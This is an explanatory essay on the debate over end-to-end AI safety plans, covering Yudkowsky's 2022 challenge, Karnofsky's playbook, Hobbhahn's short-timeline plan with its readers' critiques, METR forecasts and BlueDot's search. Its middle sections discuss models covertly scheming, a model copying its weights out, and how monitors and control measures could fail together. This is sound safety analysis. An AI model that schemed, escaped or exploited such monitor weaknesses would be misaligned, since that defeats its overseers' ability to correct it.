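# Is writing end-to-end AI safety plans a good use of alignment researchers' time?

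## What an end-to-end safety plan is and what the dispute is about

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It is part of a wider field, AI safety, which deals with serious harm from AI, up to the loss of human control over systems more capable than people. Most alignment researchers work on one problem at a time, such as how to detect deception in a model or how to supervise a system whose work people can no longer check. An end-to-end plan is a written account of every major step from present AI systems to a safe outcome. Its author has to explain how developers will train the systems and find out whether they are safe, what happens if they are not, what happens if a less careful competitor builds such systems first, and when the danger counts as over.

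In 2025 people working on AI safety disagreed about whether alignment researchers should spend their time writing end-to-end safety plans. Much of the disagreement was about opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of a researcher's time. A researcher who spends a month on a plan has a month less for object-level research, which is work on the technical problems themselves, such as experiments on models.

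### Plans and their neighbours

People in the field say "plan" for several other kinds of document, and some of the quarrel comes from that.

A research agenda lists the problems a team plans to work on and explains why the team thinks they are important. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned of the risk from advanced AI, had an agenda called Agent Foundations, a set of theoretical questions about how reasoning agents work. A team could finish an agenda like that without knowing who would use the results or whether they would come in time.

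A safety framework is a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards each one triggers. Under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, Anthropic watched for "capability thresholds" in areas such as help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025) compares this policy with similar ones from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. But a framework commits a company to a safeguard only once a model can do a certain thing, and it can leave open how anyone will invent the safeguard if it does not exist yet.

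A safety case is narrower. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use, so a new model needs a new argument. For example, a developer might argue that a model is safe enough to release as a coding assistant because it failed at every serious cyberattack in testing and the tests were good enough to reveal whatever ability it had.

A scenario forecast describes what could happen, including the mistakes people might make, whereas a safety plan has to recommend something. A forecast can therefore be good even if all it does is describe a disaster accurately. *AI 2027*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a scenario forecast about a fictional company that automates its own research month by month. It has one ending in which the AI systems wipe out humanity and another in which the company slows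 down and people keep control.

### The challenge of 2022

Calls for written plans predate the 2025 dispute. In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, published *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He wrote that worlds that survive have had a written, public plan for decades, and that the important people in them look for flaws in their own proposals instead of leaving that to others. He said our world had no plan, and he thought he could immediately point out the flaws in every candidate.

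Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, answered Yudkowsky point by point in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He did not think surviving worlds have a plan in Yudkowsky's sense, and he doubted that Yudkowsky had a clear picture of what successful plans look like in practice. In the discussion that followed, one reader said the Wright brothers had solved flight without anything Yudkowsky would have accepted as a plan. Another replied that the Wright brothers could rely on trial and error, and that Yudkowsky's point was that this will not work with AI because a failed attempt may leave nobody to try again.

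That exchange gets close to the real disagreement. Christiano granted that developers must get alignment right on the first try that matters, but denied that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before then. Someone who expects to learn a lot along the way has less use for a detailed plan at the start. Still, Christiano conceded that if the problem turns out to be severe and arrives quickly, it would be much better to begin with a plan that at least looks workable on paper, though people would still have to adapt it.

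OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (August 2022) gave as its goal an AI system aligned well enough to help solve all the other alignment problems. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares disliked the approach, which they described as using relatively unaligned AI to align AI, but they strongly supported OpenAI's decision to publish it. That December, their MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger wrote up their view as *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. The post challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to agree on a plan, write it up and announce it as the organisation's own, as OpenAI had done. Yudkowsky's impression was that neither company had a plan, even a secret one. Soares guessed that individuals inside each company had plans, or pieces of plans, on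 which the company had never agreed. Bensinger admitted in a footnote that neither man had checked with the companies.

The argument for the challenge is that writing a plan is useful even if events don't follow it, because it makes the people on a project state their crucial assumptions in one place, where they can notice conflicts. When they learn something new, they can see which assumption it affects and update everything that depends on it. Other researchers can also criticise a published plan, and organisations might start to compete to have the most sensible one. Bensinger's terms were fairly loose. A plan could branch where its authors expected to learn something decisive later, and they could be vague about details that would reveal technical secrets. But a promise to build AGI first and then be conscientious about safety did not qualify.

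MIRI's own idea of a good plan was more specific than that. In the comments, its side recommended that companies aim for a "pivotal act", a single action by an AI system that would end the period of acute danger, and choose whichever such act required the least dangerous thinking from the system. Christiano had already called the notion misguided, arguing that aligned systems can lower the risk in many ways without any one of them being decisive. So the two sides disagreed about what success would look like as well as about writing plans. If success depends on one decisive act, a plan that stops before that act omits the most important step.

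The second half of the title referred to a test for readers, who were asked to write down their own criticisms of OpenAI's document before MIRI published any, and so make MIRI's unnecessary. One reader spent about two hours on this and listed thirteen points. He identified assumptions that OpenAI relied on without defending: that failures would come with clear warnings, that the company could hold back its next model while alignment work caught up, and that an aligned system would be enough for things to go well. OpenAI had raised another worry itself, that the weakest model able to help with alignment might already be too dangerous to use. The reader complained that OpenAI described no way of noticing when an assumption had failed. He thought the plan was only a "meta-plan", because it came down to building an AI to make us smarter and then trying again.

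This looks like the process Bensinger had hoped for, but the reader claimed only three of the thirteen points as his own. He had been asked to mark what he owed to MIRI, and he listed three more as more or less direct borrowings and could not tell about the other seven. It is hard to know whether the document revealed gaps or prompted him to repeat familiar objections.

When Bensinger posted the same text on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader there said he would be very surprised if Anthropic and DeepMind had done little strategic thinking, but less surprised if they had no agreed view, or no document that set one out. The challenge had not distinguished doing the thinking from having an agreed or written plan. A company can also write a plan that has little to do with how it makes decisions. Yudkowsky knew about this danger. In *AGI Ruin* he had complained, with heavy sarcasm, that few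 organisations even saw the use of a pretend plan for the sake of appearances.

### A playbook instead of a plan

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published three months after the challenge, cited the maxim that "planning is indispensable, but plans are useless". The company argued that methods for finding and fixing safety problems are extremely hard to lay out in advance and have to come from repeated experiment. It described its own plans as short-term bets that it held loosely. But it did set out three broad cases. If alignment proves easy, the company would turn towards misuse and the social effects of AI. If it proves hard but solvable, the main job would be to find safe training methods and spread them. If it proves close to impossible, Anthropic would gather the evidence and raise the alarm, so that governments and others could stop the development of dangerous systems.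 This is close to the branching plan Bensinger had asked for. Its weak point is choosing a branch, because Anthropic also warned that the signs of the worst case might be sudden and hard to spot.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the fuller case against a single plan. To him, the word "plan" suggests that failure is the default and that success requires hitting several targets in a row, as in starting a company. He thought AI risk was different because the world had a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the safety field stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries, though he considered that chance nowhere near good enough. So he preferred a "playbook", a set of measures that each help a little if they go slightly well and a lot if they go very well, even if people badly neglect the others.

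Karnofsky listed four interventions. The first was alignment research, where modest progress might be enough if the first human-level systems turn out to be easy to align, and a large success would be a cheap technique that keeps working far above human ability. The second was standards and monitoring, which could start with a vague, voluntary rule with no penalties. Even that would make it embarrassing to scale up models nobody can show to be safe, and governments might later copy the rule and enforce it at home and abroad. The third was a careful AI company, which could pay for safety work and set an example, and with a lead of several months could use its own AI systems for alignment research. (Karnofsky disclosed that his wife is Anthropic's president and owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI, which bears on this item more than the others.) The fourth was information security, where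 a handful of very good people might make it difficult for a state to steal a powerful model, though he admitted that even a large success there would probably not be enough on its own.

The two pictures differ in how much harm it does to neglect one part of the work. Suppose a safe outcome requires five independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of success. All five succeed about one time in three, but if nobody attends to one of them and it therefore fails, the chance falls to zero. People who see the problem this way want a document that makes a missing step visible. On Karnofsky's picture, neglecting a measure loses only what it would have contributed, so people can try several things and do more of what works. He thought most of them could reasonably choose among the four by personal fit.

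Karnofsky and Bensinger are closer than their choice of words suggests. Karnofsky's measures rest on a rough story in which developers first get powerful systems that are safe, and then careful developers join forces to outnumber and restrain the careless ones. He said he published it largely so that pessimists could find the exact step at which they disagreed with him, which is also Bensinger's argument for writing assumptions down. But Karnofsky did not accept that the measures must form a single route before they are worth pursuing, though he knew that people who put the odds of survival much lower would want something more like a plan.

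### What came to a head in 2025

Christiano's concession was about a severe problem that arrives quickly, and by 2025 many in the field took a quick arrival seriously. Short timelines, the view that AI able to replace top AI researchers could arrive within a few years, weaken the case for learning as one goes, because they leave less time to try something, learn from it and try again. A project that takes two years to show results gets perhaps one more attempt. Some steps also have to start early. A company cannot secure its computers against a foreign intelligence service within a month of discovering the need. And if AI systems are to take over most safety research from people, a point known as the handoff, somebody has to decide beforehand what evidence would justify trusting them with it. In January 2025 Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, asked what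 the plan was if timelines are short and sketched one of his own.

The argument since then has been about four claims. Defenders of planning say that plans expose gaps, which is Bensinger's point about putting assumptions in one place. This supports writing plans only if people did not already know about the gaps or had ignored them.

They also hold that researchers and funders can use plans to set priorities. A planner can reason backwards from the desired outcome to the steps it requires ("backchaining"), then see which of those steps nobody is working on. Karnofsky's advice to choose work by personal fit implies that most researchers can do without backchaining. An example of somebody who changed what they worked on or funded because of a plan would be evidence that plans do set priorities.

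Critics answer that plans become outdated or mislead. Anthropic's maxim expresses the milder worry, that events will overtake any plan. A worse possibility is that readers mistake a partial or hopeful document for a finished plan. This can happen even when nobody intends to deceive. A member of DeepMind's alignment team who shared slides on the team's strategy later changed the title because some readers had taken them for the team's entire plan.

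The critics also claim that planning displaces better work. Christiano had made a related point about *AGI Ruin*. Yudkowsky thought it damning that nobody else had written such a list, and Christiano replied that the list was mainly rhetoric or teaching, which other researchers had no particular reason to prioritize. The alignment researcher Dmitry Vaintrob later raised a similar doubt about the search for complete plans. The claim about displacement is the hardest of the four to check because it requires guessing what the same people would otherwise have done.

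People also disagree about who should write the plans. Companies control the models, the computers and the decision to release, and an outsider's plan doesn't bind them. MIRI used this argument when a reader asked for its own plan. It replied that a company building AGI must have a plan, but that MIRI was not building AGI and had no organisational plan for solving alignment at the time. Even when a company publishes a plan, it may be unclear who there endorses it. The reader with the thirteen points asked who at OpenAI endorsed the text, and decided to read it as the view of an alignment team with no power over the colleagues building the next model. Independent researchers are freer to write that a company or its rivals should stop, but they have to guess at much of what happens inside the company.

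## Marius Hobbhahn's short-timeline plan and the gaps its readers found

Marius Hobbhahn wrote his plan as an outsider. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), he imagined an AI company telling him that it fully believed it would build AGI by 2027 and would carry out whatever plan he gave it, as long as the plan delayed it by no more than three months. He wanted to be able to give the best possible answer, but he did not think his own suggestions were anywhere near sufficient.

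An outsider has no authority over a company, so the thought experiment assumes a willing one. But because of the three-month limit, Hobbhahn could not, for example, tell the company to wait until scientists understood how models come to have goals, or until governments had signed a treaty.

Hobbhahn said he had intended the post to be low-effort and mainly wanted to hear other people's answers. He did not record how many hours it took. He thanked eight people for comments and discussion, including Ryan Greenblatt and Josh Clymer, who also wrote their own plans.

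### Why he wanted a plan

Hobbhahn's median forecast was that by 2027 an AI could replace a top researcher at an AI company with no loss of ability. Progress since GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, had been faster than most people expected. The companies said they expected AGI on roughly that schedule, and some former employees, who had less reason to exaggerate, agreed. He also saw no fundamental obstacle left. He had once thought there was about a 30 per cent chance that models would fail to make good use of extra computing power while working on an answer, but OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 had changed his mind.

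He argued that even readers who did not accept all of this should already want a plan if they gave such timelines more than a 10 per cent chance, and that models were becoming capable enough that it was irresponsible to carry on without one. He knew of earlier attempts, including a checklist by Sam Bowman of Anthropic and a list that Karnofsky had drawn up in 2022, but found them insufficient for the stakes, though he granted that they were not meant to be extensive plans.

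This is a good argument that somebody should have a plan, but a weaker one that alignment researchers should write it. Hobbhahn mostly aimed it at the companies. He wanted them to publish detailed plans, minus any secrets, so that governments, academics and civil society could criticise and improve them. He thought safety frameworks were a great step in the right direction but not nearly detailed enough.

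He also ranked the audiences for such a plan. A company should first explain it to its own decision-makers, even if that meant saying the plan was not very developed. The internal version should state how much risk the organisation was willing to take, and if the leaders tolerated far more than the average employee, he thought the employees should know. Outside experts at independent organisations, universities and government AI safety institutes came second. They have different incentives and are less likely to share the company's blind spots, and they could see everything if they signed non-disclosure agreements. He put the general public last on practical grounds, although he thought companies had a moral duty to explain themselves to people whose lives the technology would affect. He expected caution about public relations to make this harder.

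The ranking addresses a problem with OpenAI's 2022 document, which left a reader unable to tell who in the company endorsed it. If the decision-makers see a plan first, somebody at least has a chance to find out whether they accept it.

### Two goals and two layers

Hobbhahn thought that a company had to achieve at least two things, and that the default outcome without them was catastrophe.

Hobbhahn wanted the company to keep its model weights secure. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. A RAND Corporation report on protecting weights grades a company's defences from SL1 to SL5, and Hobbhahn asked for at least SL4 by the time an AI could replace a top researcher. If a thief stole the model, or it copied itself out of the company's computers, the copy might run without the developer's safety measures. He also wanted the company to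 guard its algorithmic secrets and ensure that no employee could retrain a model unobserved.

The other goal was that the first AI system to speed up research greatly (he suggested tenfold) must not be successfully scheming. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals the developers did not intend. The word "successfully" makes the goal easier to reach, because a company could meet it with a model that schemed, as long as the company noticed or could block whatever the model tried.

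These goals fit a particular scenario for the handoff. One project, or a small number of them, almost certainly in the United States and with government protection, would build the system and keep it from the public. The project would use the system mostly for safety research, fitting a century of human work into less than a year, and then use the results to make the next system safe. Hobbhahn said he would prefer a better-prepared world, and he knew that developers could use human-level AI for things other than building a successor. But he assumed that nobody would be willing to stop racing.

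His other assumptions were similarly cautious. He assumed there would be no major breakthrough in alignment, only improved versions of existing tools, and no major treaty or major legislation in the United States or Britain. He also assumed AGI would still be a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, trained extensively by trial and reward and connected to software that lets it use tools. He listed several more conditions without discussing them, including that the companies' leaders were trustworthy enough, that no war broke out, and that international governance was good enough.

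A plan that works under pessimistic assumptions about science should still work if the science goes better. The assumption about governments is different because it also rules out actions that people could take.

Hobbhahn sorted his measures into two layers. He thought everything in the first was essential, and compared it to asking whether a car could at least have brakes.

Much of the first layer depended on the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts. Hobbhahn considered it very lucky that so much of current models' reasoning was visible. He wanted companies to keep it that way even if this made models up to twice as expensive for ordinary uses and up to five times as expensive for high-stakes ones. The text would have to be both readable and faithful, meaning that it gave the real reasons for what the model did.

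If models' reasoning stayed readable and faithful, Hobbhahn's main defence would be monitoring. Smaller models, or simple detectors that read a model's internal activity, would check its reasoning and actions for signs of scheming or attempts to gain power. He thought this would take few resources and that nobody had tried very hard to make it work in practice. He also thought every company should have a full team on monitoring, and should focus on AI agents working inside the company before public chatbots.

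If the reasoning became unreadable or unfaithful, the main defence would be control, an approach associated with Redwood Research. Its researchers plan for the worst case, in which a model is scheming, and look for ways to use it that prevent serious harm. Hobbhahn thought the field needed about a hundred times more of this work, on the companies' most advanced systems. Whichever of the two defences was the main one, the other would be the backup.

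The rest of the first layer supported these defences. Hobbhahn thought researchers needed to know much more about when and why models scheme, and he suggested searching 100 million real model responses for signs of it. He thought companies should decide in advance what evidence would make them retrain or discard a model. They also needed to test what models could do, what models tended to do, and whether the monitors caught anything. He doubted that a company could complete all the security measures required for SL5 in two or three years, so it would have to choose among them and start early on the slowest. He said he was not an expert in security and asked for help.

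Hobbhahn's second layer included better versions of the existing methods for training models to behave well, along with basic research such as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. He supported this research but thought it too risky to depend on when time was short. The layer also included openness about plans and a safety culture of a kind he thought existed only in militaries, if anywhere. He did not expect companies to develop that culture in time. If they could manage only one part of it, he wanted their leaders to agree on what evidence would make them pause, and to look for that evidence.

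He then criticised his own plan for having no stated safety budget or acceptable level of risk. It was also inconsistent, because a company that refuses to wait more than three months might also refuse to pay more for readable reasoning. And it combined several defences without evidence that they would fail at different times. If two monitors each miss one scheming attempt in ten and fail independently, both miss about one in a hundred, but if the same tricks fool both, the second monitor adds almost nothing. Hobbhahn wanted experiments to find out which case was closer to the truth.

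### What the readers found

Hobbhahn invited readers to say what was missing from the first layer of his plan and to argue for different priorities, so the comments under his post are a small test of whether written plans expose gaps.

A reader called Akash pointed out that Hobbhahn had assumed governments would not react in time. Akash found this plausible, but said it left out all the work that could make the US government more likely to step in, or more likely to do something useful if it did. A plan centred on government would look quite different. It would include demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, briefings for senior officials by people who had practised giving them, and designs for a large public project, prepared before anyone in power asked for one. Companies that had fallen behind would also need to know whether to merge with a rival that pulled far ahead and help it, or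 to make a joint appeal to governments. Akash thought people should be very unsure whether officials would ever act, because few had foreseen how much attention ChatGPT would draw from Washington, and the attacks of September 2001 had led quickly to the Patriot Act.

Hobbhahn replied that he would love to see this in more detail. He had found writing his own post a good exercise for prioritization and thought a similar piece about governance might also produce good insights. His testimony deserves some weight because he had written a plan himself, but he did not say which priorities he changed as a result.

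Hobbhahn had stated the assumption openly, so the useful part of Akash's comment was the list of jobs that the plan left out because of it. Other readers added to the list. One wanted a way out of the international tensions that AGI would cause, and thought any good one would have to go through governments. Another asked what people would do with an aligned superintelligence. A third proposed a strategy with a different end point, in which companies would not build vastly superhuman systems and would use weaker ones to speed up the technical work of enforcing that limit.

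Another reader complained that the post contained little about alignment itself. The reader argued that control works only until it fails, and that catching a model scheming helps only if the company then stops using it, which a company in a race may not do. The reader also expected that an AI able to do a researcher's job would have to solve new problems and might use that ability to work out what its own goals implied, so it would need to have the right goals by then. The reader proposed training models to follow an authorised person's instructions and accept correction, rather than to act on ethical views of their own.

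Hobbhahn had noticed part of this difficulty. He had written that training a model to resist misuse by customers could make it less willing to accept correction from its developers, and that he was unsure how to train models for long tasks inside a company. The reader was also unsure, because a company that sells access to its model will want it to refuse harmful requests, so the comment offered only a partial solution. It is still a reason to doubt Hobbhahn's ordering, because if the reader is right, the company can't rely for long on the defences in the first layer unless the training methods in the second layer have worked.

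The reader who commented on security thought two parts of the plan conflicted. SL4 should hold off routine operations by leading state-backed hackers, but the reader expected the most capable states to steal the weights anyway if they made it a top priority. Hobbhahn's story relied on an American project keeping its lead and using it responsibly, and the project would have no lead if a rival state could take the model. The reader concluded that a plan must either explain how companies will get to SL5, perhaps with heavy government investment, or still work after a theft. Nobody in the thread replied.

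Readers also disagreed about how good companies' security already was. One, who had worked at Google for about four years from 2014, believed that Google already protected its secrets better than the US government did. Another answered that Google's own safety framework described its current practice as the industry standard and put it one step below a level that roughly matched RAND's third security level. Hobbhahn was asking for the fourth. The former Google employee was not persuaded, and also complained that the RAND report, which Hobbhahn had recommended as a good default, seemed to cover only keeping attackers out and not an AI that was itself the attacker. If so, Hobbhahn was recommending a standard that did not cover a danger he had mentioned in his own post.

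The most serious gap probably concerned other developers. A reader asked what the century of safety research would achieve even if it solved alignment for the company that did it. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model roughly comparable to o1 nine weeks after OpenAI released o1, probably without stealing anything. On that evidence, the careful company would have about nine weeks to prevent somebody else from building an unsafe system, and Hobbhahn had not explained how the research would help it do so. Nobody answered this question either, though an end-to-end plan has to answer it.

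Readers also disagreed about which futures are worth planning for. One was about 80 per cent confident that progress would come mainly from better algorithms, which leak easily, so that almost anyone could eventually train a dangerous system. Another replied that governance would be more or less useless in such a world, and that people choosing what to do should mostly ignore that possibility. The first reader did not want to give up in 80 per cent of cases. Hobbhahn had implicitly taken the second reader's side by describing a future with one or a few protected American projects.

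The remaining criticism was that Hobbhahn had overstated his claim that any plan without the first-layer measures would very likely end in catastrophe. A reader who broadly liked the plan tested this claim on a hypothetical company that keeps its models' reasoning readable and monitors it but has no control measures as a backup. Taken literally, the claim meant that catastrophe was very likely for that company. The reader thought the company would very likely keep its first research AI from scheming, and could not see how anyone could expect catastrophe without the backup unless they also expected the full plan to fail.

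Hobbhahn said this was fair. He had meant that the risk would clearly exceed what he was willing to take, or thought humanity should take, a threshold far below certain catastrophe. The correction helps a company that can't do everything, because it can compare measures by how much risk each removes instead of treating them all as necessary. It also brings Hobbhahn closer to Karnofsky's playbook than his original wording suggested.

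The post exposed gaps, but hardly any were new to the readers who pointed them out. The reader who wrote about alignment linked to their own work on it, and another who wanted a treaty linked to a proposal they had helped write. The thirteen objections to OpenAI's document may not have been new to those who raised them either. But the mismatch between the security level and the American lead was specific to Hobbhahn's plan. A reader could see it because he had put both assumptions in the same document, and Bensinger had said a written plan would make this possible.

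In Bensinger's argument, the author then updates whatever depends on the faulty assumption. More than a year later, Hobbhahn had not done this. His post still contained the call for SL4 and the prediction of catastrophe for any plan without the first layer, and the corrections were only in the comments. This is normal for a blog post, and he had presented his as an encouragement for others to write better ones.

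Clymer published his plan before the end of the month, and Hobbhahn's suggestion of a prize for the best short-timeline plan later became a proposal for a contest. In February 2025, a post about the technical safety research that Open Philanthropy wanted to fund linked to Hobbhahn's post. This suggests that someone close to the funding decisions had read it, but the link is poor evidence that it affected any funding.

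### How the forecasts aged

Hobbhahn attached a year-by-year forecast to his plan. In 2025, he wrote, AI systems would reliably do machine-learning engineering tasks that take a person two to four hours. With a lot of effort to bring out their abilities, they would sometimes produce research good enough for a conference workshop. In 2026 they would reliably do such tasks at eight hours' length, and their research would sometimes be good enough for a leading conference. AI that could replace a top researcher would arrive in 2027, and by 2028 companies would have between ten thousand and a million automated researchers.

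METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures something close to the first part of this. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. The 80 per cent horizon is shorter because it requires more reliability.

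METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the 50 per cent horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes, just short of Hobbhahn's range for that year. Later models reached the range: in January, METR (2026) estimated 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent, but a full 20 per cent cut would still leave Opus 4.5 above four hours. On this measure, the forecast for 2025 was good but slightly low.

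Hobbhahn wanted people to take short timelines more seriously, but his own forecast of eight-hour tasks in 2026 was much too low. Going from two-to-four hours to eight takes one or two doublings in a year, close to the historical trend METR had found of a doubling about every seven months since 2019. Progress was faster than that. By May 2026 METR listed a preview version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 16 hours or more, and considered longer measurements unreliable with the tasks it had. In November it published an update with much longer tasks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Drawing on a report in The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) said that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly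 every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, that is five times Hobbhahn's figure.

There are two reasons not to make too much of this. Hobbhahn had written "reliably", and a model that fails half the time isn't reliable. METR's tasks are also tidier than real work. The same month, Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark designers favour tasks a computer can mark as passed or failed, and so leave out much of the mess of an ordinary job. He cited new data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI, which gave far shorter task lengths than the benchmarks. He said that the length of task AI could handle inside OpenAI at 80 per cent reliability had grown much more slowly between June and October 2026 than in an extrapolation of METR's chart. By Naam's standard, it is far less clear that Hobbhahn was too cautious.

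The research half of the forecast is harder to score. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarised the results from MIT Technology Review. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results count against Hobbhahn's forecast for 2027, because choosing what to work on is a large part of a top researcher's job. They do not refute his forecast for 2026, since a model with poor judgement about which test is worth building might still write a good paper in a field where results are easy to check.

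They also affect the handoff. Hobbhahn's second goal applied to the first AI that speeds up research about tenfold, and in late 2026 it was hard to say how close that was. METR spent August to October inside Anthropic studying how fast the company was improving its models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with much uncertainty. Staff told METR that they still used the models mainly as assistants, yet in informal polls on the company's chat system, employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not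 speed up the whole company by the same factor.

The threshold was still far off by METR's figure, but the company had already passed it by the highest of the employees' guesses. Hobbhahn had not said how to measure the speed-up, and none of his readers asked. One came close by asking that plans account for AI accelerating some kinds of research more than others. That reader expected work limited mainly by human labour to speed up most and gave building evaluations as an example. METR's finding that models could not yet design a useful evaluation casts some doubt on that example.

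In the study at Anthropic, METR's role was also much like that of Hobbhahn's second audience, outside experts who see confidential material. The public saw less, about as he had expected. Infobae reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers move faster, so readers had to rely on METR's judgement more than they should. However, METR examined the pace of progress, not the company's safety plan.

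Hobbhahn's assumption that nobody would stop racing had mostly held. Anthropic's chief executive had called for the industry to slow down before METR published its study, but METR found that the company was moving at about twice its old speed in the months around that call. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress over the following 12 months, although it was not confident and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times. Hobbhahn's technical assumption had also held. He expected training by trial and reward to carry current systems to AGI, and it was behind much of the improvement in coding and mathematics.

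The reliance on readable chains of thought is a different kind of assumption because it has no expiry date. Hobbhahn said he would change his view if heavy training of the kind used for o1 and o3 were found to make models reason in a language people can't follow. He wanted any company that found this to tell others as soon as possible, and he would then put significant effort into decoding the language. He had already written down what the main defence should be in that case, so the plan would still be useful to a company that made the discovery, which would switch to the plan's other branch.

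His readers were less comfortable with the assumption than he was. One predicted that models reasoning in internal numerical states, as in Meta's experimental system COCONUT, would in the long run perform much better than models that reason in words, though perhaps not soon enough to matter for this plan. If so, a company that insisted on readable text would fall further behind its competitors over time, and Hobbhahn's limits of two and five times the cost might not be enough. Another reader asked how he knew that the written reasoning gave the real reasons for a model's actions. Someone who appears to be Hobbhahn replied, agreeing that common sense was not good enough and suggesting two tests: comparing how well models do with and without written reasoning, and altering the logic of the reasoning to see whether the answer changes.

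A company learns from those experiments about the model it tests and much less about the next one, especially if it has changed how it trains. So it has to recheck this part of the plan with every new system. If the check fails, the company has to fall back on control that doesn't depend on reading the model's thoughts, which is the work Hobbhahn had wanted to increase a hundredfold.

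## BlueDot's search for a complete plan and Dmitry Vaintrob's objection

Adam Jones of BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, replied to Hobbhahn's post with a summary for people deciding whether to read it. He also offered BlueDot's help, because he and his colleagues had already reviewed many existing plans and thought about what a good one would need.

BlueDot Impact looked for a complete plan because it needed to decide what to teach. Its courses prepare people for work on the risks of advanced AI, but when it advertised for a strategist, it admitted that it was not certain what those people needed to work on. *AI safety strategist work test public details*, a document for applicants, attributed this to the lack of a solid plan anywhere in the field. Without one, BlueDot found it hard to say, for instance, whether interpretability would help make AI safe. BlueDot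 has less room than a single researcher to follow a hunch about that, because its decision affects everyone who signs up for its courses.

### Four conditions that no plan met

BlueDot had four conditions for a plan. Carrying out every action in it had to leave the world in a good state. It had to be reasonably plausible that people would carry it out, which generally ruled out plans that needed companies or governments to act against their own interests. The plan had to consist of actions a student could contribute to, so a forecast of events did not qualify. And it had to cover everything that needed doing, in every country and for as long as the danger lasted.

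The first condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because BlueDot's idea of the whole problem went well beyond alignment. In *Alignment is not all you need* (2025), Jones imagined that researchers had solved "intent alignment", meaning that AI systems try to do what their creators intend, and described three problems that would remain. Companies in a race might not apply the solution properly, and one that slowed down to do so might lose its lead to a less careful competitor. Whoever had the first very capable systems might gain permanent military, economic and political dominance. And if AI did all the work, most people would have nothing to bargain with. Jones was unimpressed by people who answered the last point with "universal basic income" and no further details. He asked why a state would keep paying a population that offered it nothing in return, and whether the United States would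 share its wealth with Russia and China.

One reader didn't think the first problem was a problem, because a company that has a working alignment method but fails to use it dies just as surely as one that never had it. Jones replied that this depended on what "alignment" meant, since an AI system could serve its creators' interests without being good for the rest of the world. The reader agreed and admitted using the word in two senses.

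In January 2025 Jones spent over 100 hours on the search, reading more than 50 plans, interviewing more than ten AI safety researchers and thinking about strategy. His rough conclusion was that there were no very clear and well-publicised plans for the whole problem, or even very plausible stories about how things would go well. He published this in an article about AI safety content that people could create.

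Jones's failed search is decent evidence that no complete plan existed, since Jones had looked harder than most people would, but it is weaker evidence that anyone could have written one. BlueDot wanted a plan that would be enough to keep people safe and that everybody would be happy to follow, and these two conditions are in tension. A worldwide halt to the development of dangerous systems might be enough to keep people safe, but it requires companies and perhaps governments to give up something they badly want. A plan that everybody is happy to follow would probably let the race to build those systems continue. If no possible plan meets both conditions, a longer search would not have found one.

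### A list of routes

BlueDot Impact (2025) published a list of routes to success based on this research, and updated it that June. Three of the routes are international. A coalition of countries could be the first to build advanced AI, perhaps in a shared laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. Countries could agree not to build the most dangerous systems and send inspectors to check, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. States that can't agree could instead deter one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects.

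Another two routes are domestic. In the first, a careful company or national project could get ahead and use its lead responsibly. Jones put OpenAI's 2022 document, Bowman's checklist and a rough alignment plan of his own here. In the second, a country could accept that powerful AI is coming and strengthen its defences and institutions. Jones's remaining options were to combine several routes, or to "muddle through" by doing many useful things without committing to one theory of success. He put Karnofsky's playbook in this last group.

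Jones guessed that anyone who understood the strategies on this list would be in the top tenth of the AI safety community at strategy. If he was right, most people in the field did not know the main options, and a short catalogue could help them even if it recommended nothing. He also noticed that people he talked to often forgot that the strategies can be combined. For example, the threat of sabotage might make a treaty more attractive, and a treaty might give a careful project more time for safety work.

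BlueDot had set out to find a plan, but the list does not assign work to anyone. Jones ended by suggesting that different groups pursue different strategies at the same time, with loose coordination. That is closer to Karnofsky's advice than to the single plan BlueDot wanted.

### Trying to build one

BlueDot Impact also tried to write the missing plan itself. Its published notes on the attempt describe eleven methods in five groups and are unusually frank about what went wrong.

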